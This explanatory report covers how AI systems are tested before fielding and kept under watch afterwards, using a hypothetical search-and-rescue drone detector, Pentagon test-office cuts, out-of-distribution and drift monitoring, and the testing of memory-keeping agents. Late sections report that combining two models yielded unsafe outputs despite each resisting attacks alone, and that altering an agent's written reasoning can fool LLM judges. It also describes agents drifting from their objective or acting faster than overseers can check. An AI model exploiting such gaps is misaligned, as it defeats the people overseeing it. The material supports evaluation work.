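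| Volunteers fly no higher than the engineers did | Logs from 20 training flights | Flights at 120 metres instead of 60 |
| Crews and testers mean the same by "clear" | Both groups judged the same 30 photographs | Frequent disagreement |
| Lost walkers are as easy to detect as the volunteers were | None | A lower rate for people partly under trees |

No evidence supports the last step, because the volunteers in the trials lay in clearings. Until somebody tests the detector on people partly under trees, the service should narrow its first verdict to "clear day, open ground".

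On clear days, the other steps don't have to be perfect. The lower bound is 93.5 per cent, so the detector could lose about one in seven of the people it now marks and still reach the 80 per cent threshold. The service only has to show that the volunteers' habits reduce detections by less than that. At dusk there is no margin, so any loss could push the true rate below the threshold.

### Who draws the map, and for whom

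Whoever draws the map makes dozens of small choices, such as where mist ends and whether a blurred figure counts as visible. If that person also chose the detector, or works for its manufacturer, the choices may all favour the detector even if nobody cheats. A small rescue service can't afford a separate test office, but it can have someone from a neighbouring service set the threshold and judge the images, and it can record every time its own head overrules a verdict.

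Congress created a separate office to oversee the US military's operational testing, DOT&E, in 1983 after failures in weapons testing. Its director reports to the defence secretary and to Congress. The office decides whether programmes on its oversight list may depart from the defence department's manual on testing AI.

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30 and eliminate all but one of its senior executive posts, according to Military Times. Some of the 126 posts were empty, and Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) put the number of civilians working there at 82. Staffing had partly recovered to 45 positions by that September.

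GAO reported in June 2026 that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee the 173 weapon programmes on its list. The staff who assess individual programmes said they had to take on more programmes, or ones outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. A stoppage on a support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months.

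The risk of undocumented shortfalls is the staff's own judgement, and Military Times notes that GAO confirmed no case of a faulty system getting through. The oversight list had shrunk from 265 programmes, partly because some had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. GAO made no formal recommendations, but it raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of programmes on the department's faster acquisition route. Only 15 of about 110 such programmes were on the list.

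The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the memo that ordered the cuts, says an internal review found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of good weapons. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) supports part of this case. It calls for testers to join programmes early and to combine data from manufacturers, development and operations, since problems are much cheaper to fix before a design has settled. The acting director also says the office has kept its objectivity and independence. Early involvement probably catches more faults, but testers who helped shape a design may find it harder to fail it later.

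Critics want the cuts reversed. In an August 2026 letter published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), a Democrat, they complained that the department had produced no analysis to justify the cuts. They also objected that the testing office had taken its unclassified annual reports off its public website. An official said the reports were removed because adversaries could use AI to assemble a profile of American weaknesses from them, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That danger is real, because knowing where a weapon fails helps an enemy. But without the reports, outsiders lose a way to check whether the testers are still finding faults.

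### Fielding early or waiting

The rescue service must decide whether to issue the detector this autumn, with most of its map blank, or wait for more trials. It can estimate the harm of waiting by considering 100 searches in the damp valley, each for one lost person, with 30 on clear days, 30 at dusk and 40 in fog. It scores the harm as before and, for simplicity, assumes that searching by eye works equally well in all three conditions.

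| Policy | Points of harm |
|---|---|
| Search by eye and wait | 40 |
| Use the detector on clear days, and rely on searching by eye otherwise | 31 |
| Use the detector everywhere | 47 |

On these figures, issuing the detector early is better than waiting only if it is issued with restrictions. It remains better unless crews break the ban on using it in fog in more than 56 per cent of foggy searches. The weakest assumption is about searching by eye, which is surely harder in fog. If crews searching by eye did as badly in fog as the detector does, the ban would achieve nothing.

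The sum captures the main argument for fielding early, which is that people get hurt while testing continues. Early use can also reveal conditions that nobody thought to list. And by the time a long test programme completes its map, the system and the opponent may both have changed.

Pentagon leaders make this argument about war. According to Military Times, Hegseth said in a November 2025 speech that the department meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three January 2026 memoranda that applied the same urgency to AI. According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, Hegseth told commanders that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI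 Development* quotes him as saying that the department now treats barriers in testing, among other areas, as operational risks.

This makes sense because a bad alternative justifies using a weaker system, which is also why the threshold for a night search fell to 50 per cent. But that holds only if someone has measured the system's weakness. Without knowing how a system performs in smoke or under jamming, nobody can say whether fielding it lowers or raises the operational risk.

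Those who favor waiting doubt that the restrictions will last. A crew that finds someone by breaking the ban will tell everybody, but crews may never learn whom they missed in fog, so the rule looks foolish even when it is right. Because misses can go unnoticed, the service may also learn little about them from months of use. Once an army has bought thousands of units and trained around them, withdrawing them is expensive, and an opponent will have had time to study them. The people at risk may also have had no say, like the allied aircrew whom Patriot batteries shot down in 2003.

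Delaying fielding helps only if the service uses the time to test. Some of the delay is also avoidable. CNAS (2025) suggests adapting test safety rules for uncrewed systems, whose failures put fewer lives at risk, so that tests can go faster. Early fielding also needs to be followed by testing, so a restricted verdict could change to "do not use" on a set date unless new trials support it.

Official guidance may not explain how to do this mapping. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) traced an imaginary AI targeting program through the planning rules for the Pentagon's software purchases and compared it with an ordinary flight-planning program. The rules covered testing and frequent releases reasonably well, but gave weak or no direction on tracing models or deciding when to retrain them, so each program office had to work out its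 own answer. Lugo and Davis studied documents rather than real programs, and a capable office may fill the gaps without difficulty.

An army that fields a system before it finishes testing needs faster testers than one that tests first, because they must be able to revise the map within weeks of a unit reporting poor performance. But GAO found that DOT&E's remaining staff already had more work than they could handle.

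## Knowing when the evidence no longer applies

By the time a unit reports poor performance, somebody has already relied on the system where they shouldn't have. To find out sooner, the rescue service makes two checks after it issues the detector. During each flight, it checks whether conditions are still within those allowed by the map of permitted use. Between flights, it checks whether the drone, the crews or the hillside have changed since the trials in ways that make the evidence behind the map out of date.

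### From score to fallback

*Out-of-distribution detection* looks for inputs unlike those a model learned from. It starts by giving each input a score for how unfamiliar it is. Some methods use the model's own doubt, so that low confidence counts as unfamiliar. Others use *features*, the numbers that a network computes from an image just before it gives an answer. Write $e(x)$ for the features of image $x$, $\mu_c$ for the average features of the training images in class $c$, and $\Sigma$ for a matrix that records how much the features normally vary. A common score is the squared distance to the nearest class:

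$$s(x) = \min_c\,(e(x)-\mu_c)^\top\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(e(x)-\mu_c).$$

$\Sigma^{-1}$ gives more weight to a gap in a feature that hardly varies among the training images than to an equal gap in one that varies a lot.

The evaluator then chooses a threshold. If 5 per cent of familiar images score above it, the alarm will falsely flag about 5 per cent of similar images in the field. The evaluator can set this false-alarm rate using only familiar images, but needs unfamiliar images to measure the detection rate, the share of them that the alarm catches. That rate depends on which unfamiliar images the evaluator picks. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, want requirements to state both rates as numbers instead of asking for "a robust OOD detector".

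A score above the threshold raises an alarm, which must lead to a fallback. The drone's crew might search by eye and list the ground as unsearched by the detector. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) points out that a self-driving car on a highway can't switch off its perception while the images are unfamiliar. It needs a fallback that doesn't depend on those images, such as slowing down using radar.

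### How often the alarm is right

Suppose 2 per cent of the drone's images come from outside the operating envelope. The alarm catches 90 per cent of them and falsely flags 5 per cent of the rest. Out of 10,000 images, 200 are outside the envelope and the alarm catches 180. It also flags 490 of the 9,800 images inside. The share of alarms that are right is

$$\frac{180}{180+490} \approx 0.27,$$

so nearly three alarms in four are false. If a volunteer spends 20 seconds on each of the 670 alarms, that takes almost four hours, and crews will soon learn to ignore them.

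The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm, since only 20 of the 9,330 images without one are outside the envelope. Alarms are more likely to be correct when unfamiliar images are common. If these made up 20 per cent of the total, 82 per cent of alarms would be correct. At 2 per cent, the false-flag rate would have to fall to about 1.8 per cent for half of alarms to be correct, and a threshold strict enough to achieve that would probably catch fewer of the unfamiliar images.

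Researchers usually rate these methods by the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores as more unfamiliar than a random familiar one. That figure doesn't depend on how rare unfamiliar inputs are, so it can be high even when most alarms are false. The thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) describes measures based on precision, the share of alarms that are correct, as particularly informative when unfamiliar inputs are rare.

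### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Even a correct alarm shows the crew only that an image is unusual. A walker in a red jacket on fresh snow may resemble nothing in the training set and still be easy to detect, while a grey figure among grey boulders on a clear day may resemble the training images and be easy to miss. The service could check how well the alarms predict the detector's errors by labelling, say, 1,000 field images and comparing the alarms with the detector's answers.

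| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 70 | 30 |
| No alarm | 855 | 45 |

The detector is wrong six times as often when the alarm sounds as when it doesn't, so the alarm is useful. But 45 of the 75 errors occur without an alarm, and a crew that discarded every flagged answer would lose 70 correct answers to avoid 30 wrong ones.

Better tuning may not solve this. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that a model trained only to tell cats from dogs may confidently mislabel an airplane that happens to have a feature separating the two animals. In one experiment, they trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The distance score given above rated a random dog as more unfamiliar than a random familiar image only 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. Nothing in the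 network's training had required it to tell dogs from cats. In other tests, they trained a separate classifier on the features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. No alarm in the field has that advantage, yet the classifier still could not fully separate the harder sets.

They conclude that the whole approach is misconceived. That seems too strong for a rescue service, which would benefit from an alarm when mud covers the lens. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, found that unfamiliarity scores helped noticeably when new images were very different from the training images, but only marginally when they were similar. Thin smoke may well fall into the second group, because it looks much like ordinary summer haze. They propose using two scores with separate thresholds, one for whether the input is familiar and one for whether the answer is likely to be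 right. The service could then have the crew go back to searching by eye when an image is unfamiliar, and send a single image to a volunteer when an answer is doubtful.

Another limitation is that the score compares an image with the training data and not with the map. If the developer trained the detector on some foggy photographs, a new foggy image may resemble them closely enough to raise no alarm, even though the trials showed that the detector fails in fog. The score can also raise an alarm within the intended conditions. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a rare European road sign, which lies within the intended conditions of a car built for Europe but may still be unlike the data used to train its model.

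### Measuring the conditions directly

For many of its limits, the service doesn't have to infer anything from the images. It can measure the condition itself.

| Measurement | Alarm | Fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Images processed per second, and processor temperature | Fewer than five images a second | Fly more slowly, or land and let the drone cool |
| Age of the newest image on the crew's screen | More than 30 seconds | Treat the live view as lost and check the stored images after landing |
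| Sharpness of a test chart, photographed before launch | Blurred lines | Clean the lens and repeat |
| Height above the ground | More than 60 metres | Descend and fly the strip again |

Suppose one of these monitors catches 99 per cent of the times when conditions are outside its limit and gives a false alarm 0.1 per cent of the rest of the time. If conditions are outside the limit for 2 per cent of flying time, about 95 per cent of its alarms would be correct. The alarms also show the crew what is wrong, which an unfamiliarity score doesn't.

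Gauges cover only what somebody thought to measure, however, and none can detect that the figures on the hillside are now mostly rescuers. Gauges can also break. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees will show a cool processor until the processor shuts down, so the service should treat a reading that never changes as a fault. Hodge and colleagues want monitors to cover the sensor data, the flow of data, delays in the model and the model's answers as well. Each added monitor uses computing power, and on a hot drone an extra program could cause the slowdown that the thermometer is meant to warn of. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, includes delay and computing load among the practical criteria for judging these methods.

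### Drift tests and spot checks

Conditions can also change without any single image being unusual. A *drift test* compares a batch of recent inputs with the inputs in the original trials.

One version uses the control chart from factory quality control. If 5 per cent of the trial images scored above the alarm threshold, a week with 2,000 images should produce about 100 that do. Chance alone would rarely take the count outside the range from 71 to 129, which is three standard deviations either way, so a count of 150 is worth investigating. The range is too narrow for frames from the same flight, which aren't independent, so the service should compare whole flights instead. With very large batches, the chart can flag changes too small to matter in the field, such as a rise from 5 to 5.2 per cent across 200,000 independent images.

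The *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test* compares the whole distribution of a measurement, such as image brightness, in two batches of data. It takes the share of each batch below each possible value and finds the largest gap between the two shares. If 30 per cent of the trial images and 55 per cent of this month's are darker than some level, the largest gap is at least 25 percentage points, perhaps because crews now fly later in the day.

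The service should always compare new results with those from the original trials. If it compared each month with the one before, the detector could lose a point a month without raising an alarm and be 12 points worse after a year. For this reason, Richard and colleagues recommend pairing any baseline that updates itself with a fixed one.

Drift tests detect change, which may be harmless or even helpful. Somebody has to supply correct answers from the field to show whether the detector has become worse. Checking random images is slow, because if 20 in 10,000 image patches contain a person, a volunteer would have to examine 500 on average to find one. The service would learn more by placing volunteers at known spots during training flights. The detector marked 95 per cent of people on clear days in the trials, so 40 of these checks over a season should produce about two misses. If the service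 investigates after six or more misses, it would have about a 1.4 per cent chance of a false alarm when the detector still marks 95 per cent of people, and about an 84 per cent chance of catching a fall to 80 per cent.

When a ground team finds someone in a real search, the service can also check whether the drone had already flown over that person without marking them. It can't do this for people nobody finds, and they may be the ones the detector is most likely to miss.

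### Events that reopen the evidence

Collecting 40 checks takes a season, which is a long time to wait. But the service learns of some changes on the day they happen, so it can act before any results decline. It agrees in advance which changes will trigger revalidation and what check each one requires.

| Trigger | First check |
|---|---|
| New sensor | Fly the old and new cameras together over the same people |
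| New theatre (region of operations) | Compare local conditions with the test record and fly the missing combinations |
| New model version | Rerun the stored images and study the people whom only one version finds |
| New user group | Repeat the workload trial with the new users |
| New opponent tactic | Run fresh searches against that tactic |

A trigger needn't invalidate all the test results. A new camera, for example, doesn't affect how well the crews read a map. But some effects are easy to overlook. If a new model draws more power, the battery tests need to be revisited.

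The service also cannot respond to a change it doesn't know about. The company behind its rented cloud detector might update the model overnight without telling the service. To detect this, the service could send the same 200 images every morning and compare the answers with the previous day's.

A DoD manual requires programme managers to write down the criteria that will trigger new operational tests after fielding. Each test strategy must also include a monitoring plan that identifies changes in the design or the environment, and testers must make it possible to detect data drift in time. The manual sets no minimum for how big a change must be to trigger new tests, so a programme could comply with criteria that no change would ever meet.

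Some changes, such as lens wear, happen gradually, with no event to mark them. Evidence affected by these changes needs an expiry date, which can depend on how far the results are above the required threshold. On clear days, the lower bound on the detection rate is 13.5 points above the threshold, so wear that lowered the detection rate by one point a month would use up that margin in about 13 months.

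### Agents that keep memory and choose their own tools

Suppose the service now adopts an AI agent that plans searches. The agent reads old reports, decides which maps and forecasts to consult, hands some tasks to other agents and keeps notes. After three lost walkers are found beside lakes, its notes may lead it to send drones to lakes first. It would then no longer behave as it did in the tests, but none of the triggers above would apply because nobody has updated the software.

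Armed forces are already adopting such systems. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, in which agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. The department promised rigorous testing, but Richard and colleagues doubt that established methods can provide it, because those methods rest on eight assumptions that agents weaken. The planning agent could weaken all eight.

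| Assumption | How the planning agent could break it |
|---|---|
| Testers can sort possible behaviour into classes and sample each class | Moving a spare team and moving the only team near a casualty both count as "reassign a team" |
| Testers can specify the inputs in advance | The agent decides what to read |
| The set of connected tools and systems is fixed | Somebody connects a police database after the tests |
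| Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | Notes from one trial affect the next |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The notes grow with every search |
| The objective stays fixed | "Find the walker" becomes "cover the most ground" |
| Parts behave in the whole system as they did alone | Two agents make sound plans that need the same drone |
| A person can understand the system and has the authority and time to stop it | The agent reassigns teams faster than the duty officer can check |

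Small variations also accumulate over a long task. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5 per cent chance of differing between two runs, the runs would match completely only 36 per cent of the time. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment on how models behave in combination. An attacker who combined two models obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time, although each model complied less than 3 per cent of the time when attacked alone. They add that the attacker combined the models deliberately and that the experiment did not involve an orchestrated command system.

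Richard and colleagues' study is a literature review with interviews, not a field trial. They extracted 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and spoke to about a dozen experts chosen through personal contacts. They mainly inferred the strain on test methods from how agents and methods work, rather than measuring it. The study gives buyers good reason to question old methods, but does not estimate how often an agent will go wrong because of them. Richard and colleagues also concede that classified programmes, or software teams that test and reauthorise their products continuously, may already meet some of the requirements.

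Agents may need retesting more often than human staff officers do, even though officers also remember things, choose their sources and reinterpret orders. Armies don't retest officers every month, but they have long experience of how people fail, and two officers seldom make identical mistakes, whereas a hundred copies of one agent might. A sceptic could more reasonably object that a buyer can restore several of the assumptions by wiping the agent's notes after each search, fixing its list of tools and refusing unannounced updates. Richard and colleagues reply that freezing an agent's memory can remove the ability the buyer wanted.

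A trial could measure how much would be lost. The service could run two copies of the agent for six months, one that keeps its notes and one that starts afresh each time, and give both the same 50 recorded searches every month. If their plans stayed equally good, that would be evidence against the worry that test results go out of date, at least for this agent. If the copy with notes did better, its old test results would be out of date, but they would err on the safe side by understating how well it plans.

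### Narrower claims about an agent

Richard and colleagues don't think the published record can support a broad claim such as "the agent plans searches safely". They think it could support narrower ones if the methods behind them mature.

The service could limit the agent to a stated role, such as proposing search areas for lone walkers in mapped valleys, with no power to dispatch anyone. It could then judge whole runs instead of final plans, by checking what the agent read, which tools it used and in what order. A sensible plan based on last year's map should count as a failure, because the outdated map may make a later plan wrong. Reading every run takes a lot of work. A second language model could do some of it, but such judges are easy to mislead. According to Richard and colleagues, changing an agent's written reasoning while leaving its actions alone can raise a judge's false-positive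 rate by up to 90 per cent. They consider these judges better suited to exploration and triage than to certification.

Separate software can also enforce a few strict rules before the agent's choices take effect, for instance by blocking any plan that leaves a drone without enough power to return. This works only for precise rules, so it can't enforce an instruction as vague as "search sensibly".

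Finally, the service can measure how much the agent varies. It might run one recorded search 30 times from the same set of notes and find that the agent sends a drone to the right gully within an hour in 24 of the runs. If the agent does so in 22 of 30 runs next month, that is ordinary variation, but a drop to 10 means something has changed. The service can then swap parts of the notes in and out to find which part is responsible.

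### Expiry conditions and named owners

Some uncertainty will remain that no available test can remove. Richard and colleagues propose giving it defined conditions for expiry and assigning someone to own it. The service's entry for its planning agent might read:

> We have tested the agent only with notes from up to 50 searches. This evidence expires after the 50th search, when anyone connects a new tool, or on 1 March, whichever comes first. The head of operations is responsible for this risk. After the evidence expires, the tested notes should be restored and searches should be planned by hand until the head of operations has accepted new results.

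The owner needs the authority to stop the agent and the time to look at its results. A head of operations who is short of planners may be tempted to renew the entry without new tests, so somebody else should countersign each renewal. To look for problems before the expiry date, the service could keep a frozen copy of the agent as tested, as Richard and colleagues also suggest. It would give the frozen copy and the agent in use the same sample of live searches and check how far their plans differed.

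Restoring or correcting the notes can be hard because errors can return from other copies. If a crew tells the agent that a bridge has reopened, for example, an old summary or another agent may still list it as closed. The service should trace a few corrections through the system to check whether they reach every copy.

Nobody yet knows how much an agent's behaviour must change before it should be retested, returned to an earlier version or withdrawn. Richard and colleagues call this a primary unresolved issue, so the limit of 50 searches is only a judgement. The service can adjust the limit by recording what each recheck finds, but it should be slow to relax it. After ten independent rechecks in a row with no meaningful change, the chance of finding one at the next could still be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.
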